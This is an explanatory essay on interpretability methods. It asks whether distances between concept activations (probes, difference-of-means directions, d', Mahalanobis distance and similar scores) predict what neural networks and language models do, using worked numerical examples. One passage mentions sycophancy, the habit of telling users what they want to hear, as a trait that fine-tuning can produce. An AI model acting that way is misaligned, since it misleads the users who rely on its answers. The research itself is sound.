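# Does the geometric separation of concept activations predict what a neural network does?

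## What is meant by separation, and by behaviour?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by computing long lists of numbers in successive layers. Researchers can record those numbers and look for signs of what the network learned in training. A common method measures how far apart the numbers for inputs that contain a concept are from the numbers for inputs that don't. People then take a large distance as a sign that the network has learned the concept, or use it to predict what the network will do. But "learned" and "do" can each mean several things, and a network can meet one meaning without meeting the others.

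### From a request to a point in space

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes how a language model processes text. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's vector in a table. A vector is an ordered list of numbers, usually more than a thousand in these models. A stack of layers then transforms the vectors, each layer adding information from other tokens. The word "bank" has one vector in the table, but after a few layers its vector can differ between a sentence about rivers and one about loans. After the last layer, a linear step turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model converts these scores into probabilities and uses them to pick the next token.

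An activation is the vector a network produces at one layer for one input. A language model produces one for every token at each layer, so a ten-token request leaves 280 activations in a 28-layer model, and the researcher has to choose among them. Many choose the last token, because in most language models each position receives information only from earlier ones, so only the last can draw on the whole request. Each layer mostly adds to the activation it receives. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the activation after a layer as the activation before it plus the outputs of the layer's two components, an attention module that moves information between tokens and a small network that works on each token separately. This running total is called the residual stream. What an early layer adds to it can survive to the end, which is one reason to hope that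 a pattern in the middle of a model has some bearing on the output.

Image classifiers have the same outline, with pixels at one end and class labels at the other.

The concept could also be politeness. In *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013) gathered requests between Wikipedia editors and between users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Five people rated each of more than 10,000 of these requests on a slider from very impolite to very polite. A researcher could use the most polite quarter as the concept set and requests from the middle of the scale as the baseline set, and run both through a language model.

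All five raters put a Wikipedia request on the same side of the politeness scale in 51% of cases in the top quarter, but in only 8% and 3% of cases in the two middle quarters, so "neutral" is a much vaguer label than "polite". Searching for the word "please" would not be a reliable way to collect polite requests, because requests with the word in the middle of a sentence ("Could you please say more") tended to get above-average ratings, while those with it at the start ("Please do not remove warnings") tended to get below-average ones. In any measurement, the concept is whatever actually distinguishes the two sets of requests.

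Each activation is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the vector has numbers, and each set of requests forms a cloud of points. The mean of a cloud is its centroid, and its spread is how widely the points scatter around that centroid. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the polite requests averaged (5, 2) and the neutral ones (2, 2). The difference-of-means direction, which is the vector from the baseline centroid to the concept centroid, would be (3, 0). Whether a gap of 3 is large depends on the spread. If individual requests scatter by about half a unit, the clouds barely touch, but if they scatter by ten units, the clouds overlap too much for anyone to sort a new request with any confidence. Separation scores therefore usually compare the gap with the spread, though the formulas vary.

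### Reading, removing and adding

A linear probe tests whether a simple rule can sort the points. The rule multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. In the two-number example, "polite if the first number exceeds 3.5" is such a rule. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the name and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Training the probe on the activations does not change the network.

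Ablation goes further and interferes with the run. The researcher picks a direction *w* and subtracts from the activation *h* whatever part of it lies along *w*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

With *w* = (3, 0), the polite centroid (5, 2) and the neutral centroid both become (0, 2). The model then continues from the altered activation, and the researcher checks whether the output has changed. If it hasn't, the test is inconclusive because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the network may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the same answer in another way.

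Steering adds a vector to an activation, whereas ablation removes something from it. Adding (3, 0) to the activation of an average neutral request moves it from (2, 2) to (5, 2), which is the polite centroid. Steering tests whether the model then responds as it would to a polite request. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) distinguishes using a direction to detect a concept from using it to push the model towards that concept, and notes that researchers often steer with a direction they found by probing.

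Unlike ablation and steering, fine-tuning changes the network's weights, by continuing its training on a narrower dataset, such as a few thousand courteous customer-service replies. The same polite and neutral requests will then produce different activations, and so two new clouds. In data augmentation, the developer adds altered copies of the training examples, such as cropped images or paraphrased requests, and keeps the original labels, hoping the network will learn to treat superficial variants alike.

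### Why distance ought to matter

The best argument starts at the end of the network. In an image classifier, as Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, describe the standard set-up, the last layer holds a weight vector *w* and a constant *b* for each class. It computes *w* · *h* + *b* and chooses the class with the highest score. Two images with the same activation *h* must get the same label, whatever the weights. More generally, the difference between two images in their score for a class is

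*w* · (*h*₁ − *h*₂)

so a classifier can only tell cats from dogs if their last-layer activations differ. A language model's final step has the same form, with one weight vector per token.

If the difference *h*₁ − *h*₂ is at right angles to every weight vector, the product in the expression is zero, and the output is the same however far apart the two activations are. The activations must be some distance apart for the outputs to differ, but a large distance in an arbitrary direction does not guarantee that they will.

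Training gives another reason to expect a link. Alain and Bengio note that the usual training objective for classifiers directly pushes the last layer to make the classes linearly separable. Papyan and colleagues kept training image classifiers long after they had stopped making errors on the training images, and found that the networks drifted towards a state in which each activation sits at the centroid of its class and the network picks the class with the nearest centroid. These results need not hold in the middle of a network, where, in Alain and Bengio's account, any linear separability arises only as a by-product.

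For the middle layers, people rely on a different idea, the linear representation hypothesis. It goes back to older word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman", as if a single direction stood for gender. Elhage and colleagues made the phrase popular in 2022 with the claim that networks represent features of the input as directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) quote their reason in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. A typical layer is a linear function followed by a non-linear one, so if a feature lies along a direction, a neuron in the next layer can detect it in a single step.

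Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a weak form of the claim, that networks represent some or many of the features they use as directions, from a strong form, that they represent all or the vast majority this way. Smith thought the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, which still seems about right. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects supporting examples, including sentiment, truthfulness, and the latitude and longitude of places. On the other side, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. No single direction captures a circle, and the centroid of all seven days falls in the middle, away from every day.

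The weak form has a different problem in that it is nearly impossible to refute. A defender can answer any counterexample by saying that this feature was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim to name the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset. Their best example is a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% on the same boards when researchers redefined the concept as whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. So if politeness forms a direction at layer 15 of one model for Wikipedia requests, this has been shown only for that layer, that model and those requests, and other cases need checking.

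*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) notes that separating two sets with a probe does not guarantee that the concept has a consistent direction one could manipulate. Even when it does, the best direction for reading the concept can be different. Garg and colleagues model an activation as a sum of features, each with its own representation vector, and show that a good probe for one feature has to be nearly at right angles to the representation vectors of the others. Suppose politeness adds (1, 0) to an activation and length adds (1, 1). A probe along (1, 0) would classify long requests as polite. The probe (1, −1) is unaffected by length and measures politeness exactly, but it points 45 degrees away from the direction that politeness adds.

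Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make the point more abstractly in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Doubling the scale of a coordinate doubles the matching entry of a difference-of-means vector, but the matching entry of a probe has to halve to give the same reading. The vector and the probe are therefore different kinds of object, although a computer stores both as lists of the same length.

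### Decodable, learned, used

Suppose, then, that the polite and neutral clouds lie well apart. Three claims are now within easy reach, and they need different evidence.

The modest claim is that politeness is decodable, meaning that someone with access to the activations can read it off. Lee and colleagues make this precise by requiring that some linear readout keep the average error on the stated data below a tolerance fixed in advance. A separation score is fairly direct evidence about this claim, since two clouds of activations with a wide gap and little spread are easy to tell apart.

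Separation between the activations for polite and other requests is not enough to show that the network learned politeness in training. The word "please" has its own entry in the token table, so even a model with random weights will tend to give requests with "please" different activations from requests without it. Alain and Bengio noted that their probes could use information from the layers of an untrained network. Attributing the separation to training requires a comparison, for instance with the same network before it was trained.

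A further claim is that the network uses politeness to produce its output. Belinkov (2021) observed in *Probing Classifiers* that early work on probes largely took this for granted. Lee and colleagues test it by changing the representation of the concept and checking whether the output changes as a change in the concept would predict. Whether the network uses politeness also depends on the task. A model that translates an English request into French has to choose between the familiar *tu* and the formal *vous*, and the politeness of the request is a good guide. When asked for the sum of two numbers, the same model should give the same answer to a polite user and a curt one, though politeness might be just as decodable in both cases.

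*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that probes should serve only to generate hypotheses about what a network uses, and that interventions must then confirm those hypotheses. The same caution applies to the distance between centroids, because measuring it doesn't involve an intervention either.

### What can count as behaviour

"Behaviour" can also mean several things. A separation score could predict at least four outcomes, and researchers need a different comparison to test each one.

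One meaning of behaviour is accuracy on new data. Studies usually compare networks, or layers of one network, to see whether those with better-separated classes make fewer mistakes on inputs that were not used in training. The result can depend heavily on how much the new data differ from the training data. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier, not a neural network, to sort polite from impolite Wikipedia requests. It got 84% right on other Wikipedia requests and 68% on requests from Stack Exchange. A separation score that predicts accuracy on data from the same source may therefore not predict accuracy on out-of-distribution data, which come from a different source.

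Behaviour can also mean the model's response to a single input. Here the network stays the same and the inputs vary, and the question is whether the model treats a request deep inside the polite cloud differently from one near its edge. Anyone who wants to use activations to flag a dangerous request before the model answers it needs to know this for individual requests, which an average over thousands of them cannot show.

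A trait acquired in fine-tuning is a different case because the network itself changes. Barez and colleagues mention sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, among the worrying traits that can arise this way. The researcher compares a model before and after fine-tuning, or several models fine-tuned on different data, and asks whether activations and behaviour shift together.

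The last kind of behaviour is the response to steering, which studies often compare across concepts. Braun used 36 sets of two-choice questions about the conduct and personality of an AI assistant to ask why adding a steering vector shifts the answers reliably for some traits and hardly at all for others. Braun measures the size of the effect and its reliability separately, because a vector can move the average answer in the intended direction and still push a sizeable share of individual answers the wrong way.

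## How is the distance between concept and baseline activations computed?

To measure the distance between activations for polite and neutral requests, researchers must choose which inputs to compare, which layer to record, which token position to use and which formula to apply. Any of these choices can change the result, so two papers that both report "separation" may have measured quite different things.

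### From inputs to centroids

The baseline set defines the concept as much as the concept set does. *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compares "This film is wonderful" with "This film is awful" and with "This film lasts two hours". The first pair differs in which opinion the sentences express, and the second in whether they express one at all. Similarly, a researcher studying politeness can use either rude or neutral requests as the baseline.

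It is easy to choose the wrong baseline. In Henry (2026), *The Concept Allocation Zone*, 31 people rated sentence pairs meant to contrast a concept's presence with its absence. None of the ten pairs for moral valence did so cleanly, because the baseline sentences expressed the opposite moral judgement instead of none. A probe separates such pairs perfectly, so no separation score could have revealed the mistake.

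Studies also differ in which layer and token position they use. Braun recorded layer 13 of a 32-layer Llama 2 model, at the token that holds the answer to a question. Henry recorded the last token at every layer. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues averaged activations over all the tokens in a sentence, at a layer about halfway through the model. In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) also averaged over tokens, but at the last layer. For image classifiers, they used the layer just before the final classification, which gives 2,048 numbers per image in one of their two networks.

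Mean pooling averages activations over all the tokens in a sentence, which dilutes anything that appears at only one of them. In a 20-token request, a shift at one token moves the average by only a twentieth as much. Recording a single token instead can miss the concept altogether. Henry cites Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found that a request's harmfulness is represented at the last token of the instruction, and refusal at the last of the tokens that follow it. Recording only one of these positions would underrate one of the two concepts.

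Averaging the recorded activations of each set then gives the two centroids. This doesn't take many inputs. Braun found that, for most of the 36 question sets, 150 pairs gave nearly the same difference-of-means direction as 500 pairs.

A small example will serve for all the formulas. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and each set has four points:

- baseline: (−1, 10), (1, 10), (0, 9), (0, 11)
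- concept: (2, 10), (4, 10), (3, 9), (3, 11)

The centroids are (0, 10) and (3, 10), so the difference-of-means vector is (3, 0). The 10 in the second coordinate represents what the two sets share, such as being English sentences that ask for something.

### Paired and unpaired baselines

In an unpaired baseline, the baseline inputs aren't matched individually with the concept inputs. In a paired baseline, each concept input is matched with a baseline input that ideally differs only in the concept. For example, one of Braun's questions offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. Braun attached the impatient answer to one copy of the question and the patient answer to the other, so the two inputs differ in a single token.

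The researcher can then subtract each baseline activation from its paired concept activation and work with the differences. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) used this method to study sycophancy, because the social situation in the prompt accounted for most of the raw activation and sycophancy for very little.

How the points are paired does not affect the distance between the centroids, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. It does affect how much the differences vary. In the example, if each concept point is paired with the baseline point three units to its left, every difference is exactly (3, 0). If the baseline points (−1, 10), (1, 10), (0, 9) and (0, 11) are instead paired with the concept points (4, 10), (2, 10), (3, 11) and (3, 9), respectively, the differences are (5, 0), (1, 0), (3, 2) and (3, −2). Their mean is still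 (3, 0), but they now vary around it.

*When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) gives the general rule. Along any one direction, with *u* the concept activation and *v* its twin,

variance(*u* − *v*) = variance(*u*) + variance(*v*) − 2 × covariance(*u*, *v*)

The more the twins share, the larger their covariance and the smaller the spread of their differences, which can make the measured gap much larger. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a gap of 0.50 standard deviations in one comparison of two training conditions when it treats the measurements as pairs, and 0.08 when it treats them as two independent samples. Those measurements came from gradients rather than activations, but the arithmetic is the same.

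So paired and unpaired scores are not interchangeable. Paired differences show whether a concept shifts the activation consistently across situations. They overstate how well anyone could recognise the concept in a new request, because a new request has no neutral counterpart to subtract. Unpaired sets are closer to that situation, but other differences between the sets can affect the result. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), when about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics, a mean-based direction pointed largely along the topic direction, with a cosine of 0.85 between them.

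### Distances with no correction for spread

The simplest score is the Euclidean distance between the centroids. Writing *μ*₁ for the concept centroid and *μ*₀ for the baseline centroid, it is

‖*μ*₁ − *μ*₀‖

that is, the square root of the summed squared differences between their coordinates. In the example it is 3. But if a later layer multiplied every activation by two, the distance would double, although the two sets would be exactly as easy to tell apart as before.

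Cosine similarity removes the effect of length by comparing only the directions in which the centroids lie from the origin:

cos = (*μ*₁ · *μ*₀) / (‖*μ*₁‖ ‖*μ*₀‖)

Cosine similarity ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction, with 0 for a right angle. Some papers report the cosine distance, 1 − cos, which ranges from 0 to 2. In the example, the cosine similarity is 100 / (10 × 10.44), or about 0.96, which looks like hardly any separation.

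That impression comes from the shared 10 in the second coordinate. Subtracting 9 from the second coordinate of all eight points leaves their positions relative to each other unchanged, but the centroids become (0, 1) and (3, 1), with a cosine of about 0.32. A high cosine between raw centroids is therefore weak evidence that two sets overlap. Real activations often have a large common part. In the sycophancy study, for example, cosines between the centroids of different forms of sycophancy were about 0.99 before subtracting the baseline and 0.63 to 0.87 after.

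### Dividing by the total spread

To set the gap against the spread, Henry uses the spread-normalised centroid distance:

*S* = ‖*μ*₁ − *μ*₀‖ / √(½(*V*₁ + *V*₀))

Here *V*₁ and *V*₀ are the total variances of the two sets. A set's total variance is the sum of the variances of its coordinates, which equals the average squared distance of its points from their centroid. In the example, every point lies one unit from its centroid, so *V*₁ = *V*₀ = 1 and *S* = 3, which means the centroids are three times as far apart as each point is from its own centroid.

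The Davies–Bouldin index turns the fraction over. For two sets it is

(*s*₁ + *s*₀) / ‖*μ*₁ − *μ*₀‖

where *s* is the typical distance of a set's points from their centroid, so lower values mean better separation. If *s* is the square root of the total variance and the two sets have the same spread, the index is just 2/*S*, or 0.67 in the example. With more than two sets, the index takes the worst such ratio for each set and averages them.

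Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, wanted a ratio because they were comparing networks of different shapes, whose activations are in different spaces. An average distance of 5 in one space can't be compared with an average distance of 5 in another.

Other scores in this group, such as the between-to-within distance ratio, need no centroids. This ratio is the average distance between two points from different sets divided by the average distance between two points from the same set. A value of 1 means no separation. Ponde and colleagues computed it using cosine distances between the language model GPT-OSS-20B's activations for sentences. The ratio was 1.41 for sentences about computer science versus lines from Shakespeare, and 1.01 for hateful versus non-hateful election tweets.

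The silhouette compares distances point by point. For each point, let *a* be its average distance to the other points in its own set and *b* its average distance to the points in the other set. Its silhouette is

(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

and the score is the average over all points. It runs from −1 to 1, with values near 0 for points on the border between the sets. By a common rule of thumb anything above 0.5 is reasonable and anything above 0.7 is strong, but such values are hard to reach in spaces with thousands of dimensions, where all distances tend to become similar. The example scores 0.46.

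All four scores count scatter in every direction, including directions unrelated to the concept. If we multiply the spread of the second coordinate in the example by ten, the baseline points become (−1, 10), (1, 10), (0, 0) and (0, 20), and the concept points lie three units to their right. The total variance of each set rises from 1 to 50.5, and *S* falls from 3 to 0.42. Yet the rule "concept if the first coordinate exceeds 1.5" still sorts all eight points correctly, with the same margin.

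### Spread along a single direction

The discriminability index *d*′ avoids this problem by measuring the spread only along the line through the two centroids. The researcher reduces each activation to one number, its position along the difference-of-means direction, and computes

*d*′ = |*m*₁ − *m*₀| / √(½(*σ*₁² + *σ*₀²))

where *m* and *σ*² are the mean and variance of those numbers in each set. In the example the positions are simply the first coordinates. The means are 3 apart and both variances are 0.5, so *d*′ = 3/√0.5, or about 4.24. Stretching the second coordinate leaves it at 4.24.

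Braun, who uses *d*′ to predict how well steering works, also rescales the line so that the baseline centroid is at −1 and the concept centroid is at +1. Each input then has a position on this scale. The concept point (2, 10) is at 0.33, which is on the concept side of the midpoint but well short of the concept centroid.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) uses only the order of the same positions. It is the probability that a random concept input lies further along the direction than a random baseline input. A value of 0.5 is chance level, 1 means that every concept input lies further along than every baseline input, and a value below 0.5 means that baseline inputs tend to lie further along. For two bell-shaped distributions with equal spread, a *d*′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76, and a *d*′ of 2 to about 0.92. Above a *d*′ of 4, the AUROC is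 so close to 1 that it barely distinguishes a large gap from a much larger one.

The line through the centroids is not always the best one to measure along, however. Fisher's criterion applies to any direction *w*:

*J*(*w*) = (*w* · (*μ*₁ − *μ*₀))² / (average within-set variance along *w*)

Along the difference-of-means direction this is just *d*′ squared, or 18 in the example. Fisher's method, also known as linear discriminant analysis, looks for the direction that makes *J* as large as possible. The answer is proportional to

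Σ⁻¹(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)

where Σ is the average of the two sets' covariance matrices, tables that list how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ plays down directions in which the sets scatter widely.

The Mahalanobis distance is the gap between the centroids in units of this full covariance:

√((*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*μ*₁ − *μ*₀))

It equals the square root of the best value of *J*, which makes it the *d*′ along the best possible direction.

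The difference matters when the clouds are tilted. Keep the two centroids, but place each set's four points at (2, 2), (−2, −2), (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) from its centroid. Each cloud now stretches along a diagonal. The clouds overlap along the line through the centroids, and *d*′ on that line drops to 2.06. Fisher's direction is roughly (1, −0.88), which subtracts most of the second number from the first. This cancels most of the diagonal scatter, so the sets don't overlap along this direction. The Mahalanobis distance is 4.37. *d*′ can therefore be low on the difference-of-means direction even when a linear probe detects the concept without error.

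| Score | Range | No separation | Round clouds | Stretched | Tilted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 0 to ∞ | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cosine of centroids | −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| *S* | 0 to ∞ | 0 | 3 | 0.42 | 1.46 |
| Davies–Bouldin (lower is better) | 0 to ∞ | ∞ | 0.67 | 4.74 | 1.37 |
| Between-to-within ratio (Euclidean) | 0 to ∞ | 1 | 1.97 | 0.86 | 1.23 |
| Silhouette | −1 to 1 | about 0 | 0.46 | −0.13 | 0.16 |
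| *d*′, difference of means | 0 to ∞ | 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 | 2.06 |
| AUROC, difference of means | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Fisher's criterion, best direction | 0 to ∞ | 0 | 18 | 18 | 19.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0 to ∞ | 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 | 4.37 |

The ratio of 0.86 and the negative silhouette are partly due to having only four points per set, but larger samples would show the same steep drop from the round clouds to the stretched ones.

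The Mahalanobis distance copes with both distortions, but it requires Σ⁻¹, which doesn't exist when there are fewer activations than dimensions. An activation in Braun's model has 4,096 numbers, and Braun used 250 pairs per behaviour. A covariance matrix estimated from those 500 activations has zero variance in at least 3,598 directions, and the formula would divide by that variance. Researchers avoid this by adding a small constant to every variance or by keeping only the few dozen directions with the most variation, but the score then depends on the constant or the number of directions. Henry avoided the Mahalanobis distance for this reason.

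Measures named after Fisher are defined in different ways, so their values may not be comparable. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues split the variance of two equally weighted, pooled sets into the average variance within the sets and a quarter of the squared distance between their centroids. Dividing the second part by the first gives a "Fisher ratio" of 2.25/0.5 = 4.5 for the round clouds, while the formula above gives 18.

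### Comparing whole distributions

Two sets can have the same centroid and still differ. The baselines of the round and stretched examples both average (0, 10), so the distance between their centroids is zero, and so are *S* and *d*′, even though the sets clearly differ in their second coordinate.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence can pick up such cases. Ponde and colleagues take one coordinate of the activation at a time, sort its values into a histogram with 50 bins for each set, and compute

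KL = Σ *P*(bin) × log(*P*(bin) / *Q*(bin))

where *P* and *Q* are the shares of the two sets that fall into each bin. They then average over all coordinates. The result is 0 when the histograms match and has no upper limit. It also depends on which set comes first, so some authors compute it both ways and take the mean.

If the sets don't overlap, as in the first coordinate of the example, the divergence is infinite because some bin has a positive *P* and a *Q* of zero. To keep it finite, Ponde and colleagues add 0.00000001 to the denominator in their work on images. The first coordinate would then score 17.4, but a constant a hundred times larger would give 12.8, so for well-separated sets the score depends mostly on the constant. Histograms of single coordinates also miss any pattern that involves two coordinates together, such as the tilt in the third version of the example.

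For that reason, Ponde and colleagues also compare the covariance matrices, dividing the size of their difference by their average size. The result was 1.24 for computer science against Shakespeare in GPT-OSS-20B, and 0.42 for hateful against non-hateful tweets. When they randomly shuffled the tweets' labels, a difference that large came up in 2.5% of trials. The equivalent figure for BERT, an older language model, was 13%. So the two clouds of tweets, whose centroids were barely apart, did not differ reliably in shape either.

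### Following one score through the layers

Most studies report separation at a single layer, often the one where it is highest. Henry computed *S* at every layer *l*, written *S*(*l*), in 35 language models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The study used 250 contrasting pairs of texts for each of seven concepts, including credibility, negation and sentiment. It first appeared in May 2026, and a revision in August withdrew or corrected many of its claims.

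The method treats *S*(*l*) as a curve, finds its peaks, and cuts it at the low points between them. Each stretch of layers between cuts is a "concept allocation zone". The zones cover the whole network by construction, so every concept has at least one in every model, and finding one is not a result in itself. A further score ranks the zones by how far the peak stands out, how many layers the zone spans, and how much of the variation at the peak lies along a single direction.

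The main finding is that separation often rises and falls more than once across a model's layers. Each concept had an average of 2.2 zones per model, down from 3.4 in the May version. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the separation for credibility had a small peak at layer 9 and a much larger one at layer 45, where *S* reached 1.17. The number of zones depends on how small a bump counts as a peak. Lowering the threshold from 10% of the maximum to 0.5% raised the total number of zones for the seven concepts in GPT-2 XL from 7 to 10.

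The change in a concept's direction between layers is more useful to anyone choosing a layer. Where a concept had both a shallow and a deep peak, the difference-of-means directions at the two peaks had average cosines of 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the concept. Random directions would have about 0.02, so the directions at the two peaks are related. But researchers who picked different peaks would be studying largely different directions under the same name. Henry leaves open whether the two directions are separate representations or one that rotates gradually.

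Henry also warns that *S*(*l*) need not rise with linear separability. The denominator contains the scatter in all directions, and in language models a few coordinates with huge variance can dominate it. Suppose one layer looks like the stretched clouds in the example, with *S* = 0.42 and *d*′ = 4.24. In the next layer the centroids are still 3 apart, but both coordinates have a variance of 4.5. *S* then rises to 1 while *d*′ falls to 1.41, so a plot of *S*(*l*) would show the concept emerging at the layer where it became harder to read.

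*S* is also hard to compare between models of different widths. If activations scattered equally in all directions, *d*′ would equal *S* times the square root of the number of dimensions, so the same *S* would mean a larger *d*′ in a wider model.

Henry fixed seven predictions before running the full analysis, and the August version confirms none of them. One predicted that concepts would form in a similar order in different models. The May version reported a median rank correlation of 0.47 with the common order, positive in all 26 models tested. The recalculation gave 0.05, with 17 of 29 models positive, which is about what chance would produce. Locating each concept at its tallest peak, instead of at its highest-scoring zone, raised the figure to 0.43. Because the result depends so much on how a concept's location is defined, it is weak evidence for a common order. The texts are another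 weakness, since a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote all of them. In a follow-up on four models, texts from a wider range of generators moved the peaks by a median of about 9% of the network's depth.

Much of the evidence on whether a peak in *S*(*l*) marks a layer that matters for the output is circular. Henry removed the difference-of-means direction at a layer and measured how far the separation fell. Removing that direction brings the centroids together at that layer by definition, so only the drop in separation at later layers is informative. A small follow-up test measured the effect on the models' next-token predictions instead. Removing the concept's own direction had a distinct effect on them in 27 of 28 models, but removing it at a peak had no more effect than removing it at comparable layers away from the peaks.

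## When does a separation score mislead?

A separation score can be large when two sets of inputs don't differ, and small when they differ clearly. It can also reflect a real difference unrelated to the concept, or change while the network's outputs stay the same. These errors have different causes, and a check that catches one will often miss the others.

### Too few inputs for the number of dimensions

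Suppose a researcher takes 500 neutral requests, labels a random half of them "polite", and records an activation *h* of 4,096 numbers for each. A linear probe can still split the two halves perfectly. It does so if its weights *w* and constant *b* make *w* · *h* + *b* equal 1 for every "polite" request and −1 for every other one, which gives 500 equations in 4,097 unknowns. These equations have a solution for every possible labelling if the activations are in general position, meaning that they have no accidental alignments such as three points on a line.

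The discriminability index *d*′ has a milder form of the same problem. Suppose both sets contain *n* independent activations from the same Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix Σ. The true centroids coincide, but the averages of two finite samples will not. In a coordinate with variance *σ*², the difference between the two sample means has variance 2*σ*²/*n*. Adding this up over all coordinates gives the average squared length of the difference-of-means vector Δ:

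‖Δ‖² ≈ 2 tr(Σ) / *n*

where tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances. The direction of Δ is pure noise, but it leans towards coordinates with high variance, because the noise is larger there. The variance of the activations along Δ therefore comes to about tr(Σ²)/tr(Σ), and dividing the squared gap by this variance gives

*d*′² ≈ (2/*n*) × tr(Σ)² / tr(Σ²) = 2*r*/*n*, so *d*′ ≈ √(2*r*/*n*)

The quantity *r* = tr(Σ)²/tr(Σ²) is the participation ratio, a measure of effective dimension. It equals the full number of dimensions when the activations vary equally in all directions, and it is close to 1 when a single direction holds nearly all the variance. These are the values of *d*′ to expect when there is no difference to find:

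| Effective dimension *r* | 50 inputs per set | 250 inputs per set | 1,000 inputs per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 300 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 4,096 | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 |

Real activations are usually far from the bottom row, but they vary widely. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), one or two directions explained 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers of some language models, while other models needed hundreds. *ManifoldKV* (2026) derives a similar square-root rule for the error in an estimated centroid. The vectors it examines, which attention modules store for each token, lie near a space of about nine dimensions. Since *r* is easy to compute, a study can report it next to *d*′.

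Braun computed *d*′ on the same 250 pairs per behaviour that defined the direction, so those values contain some of this noise. The formula doesn't give the exact amount, because two inputs that share a question are not independent. Henry's spread-normalised distance *S* is much less affected by this noise, because it divides the same chance gap by the total spread, which gives √(2/*n*) regardless of the effective dimension. For two independent sets of 250, that is 0.09, far below the peak of 1.17 that Henry found for credibility.

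The simplest control is to find the direction with one part of the data and compute *d*′ on the held-out part. If there is no true difference, 250 new inputs per set will give a *d*′ of about 0.07 on average, whatever the dimension. But a held-out score can be low simply because the researcher had too little data to find the direction. If the true centroids are two standard deviations apart and the activations vary equally in all 4,096 dimensions, then with 250 inputs per set, *d*′ will be about 6.1 on the data that defined the direction and 0.66 on new data, because most of the estimated direction is noise. With 50 dimensions, the two figures would be 2.1 and 1.9.

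A permutation test shows how large a score chance alone can produce. The researcher shuffles the labels, recomputes both the direction and the score, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If only 20 shuffles reach the real score, chance would produce such a score about 2% of the time. Each shuffle has to repeat every choice the researcher made. If the real score is the best of 32 layers, the shuffled score must also be the best of 32. With paired inputs, the researcher should swap labels within pairs instead of shuffling them freely.

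### A few coordinates with very large values

Effective dimension is often low in language models because a few coordinates vary far more than the rest. Ethayarajh reported in 2019 that the activations of two random words tend to have a high cosine similarity, a property called anisotropy. In a space with 768 dimensions, random vectors with no preferred direction would have cosines within a few hundredths of zero. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) found average cosines well above that in models for several kinds of data, not only text.

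Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so each coordinate's contribution can be calculated. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) calculated these contributions for 500,000 random pairs of tokens in four language models with 768 coordinates each. In two layers of one model, XLNet, a single coordinate supplied more than 99% of the average similarity. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. Timkey and van Schijndel called such coordinates rogue dimensions.

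Subtracting the mean removes the constant part of a rogue dimension's value, but the value also varies a lot from token to token, which can still distort the score. When Timkey and van Schijndel deleted one coordinate from layer 11 of BERT, the new cosine similarities explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones. They reached similar conclusions using Euclidean distance.

They also set coordinates to zero one at a time and measured how much the models' predictions changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity had almost no effect. The mismatch between a coordinate's contribution to similarity and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT, and Kovaleva and colleagues found in 2021 that removing outlier dimensions harms that model. Dominant coordinates therefore aren't always useless, but a coordinate's contribution to cosine similarity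 is a poor guide to its influence on the output.

Rogue dimensions can also hide a real difference. Suppose politeness shifts one coordinate by 3, with a standard deviation of 1, while an unrelated coordinate has a standard deviation of 100. With 250 inputs per set, the two sample means of the unrelated coordinate will typically differ by chance by about 9. The difference-of-means vector is then roughly (3, 9), which points mostly along the unrelated coordinate, and *d*′ along this vector is about 0.1, compared with 3 along the politeness coordinate.

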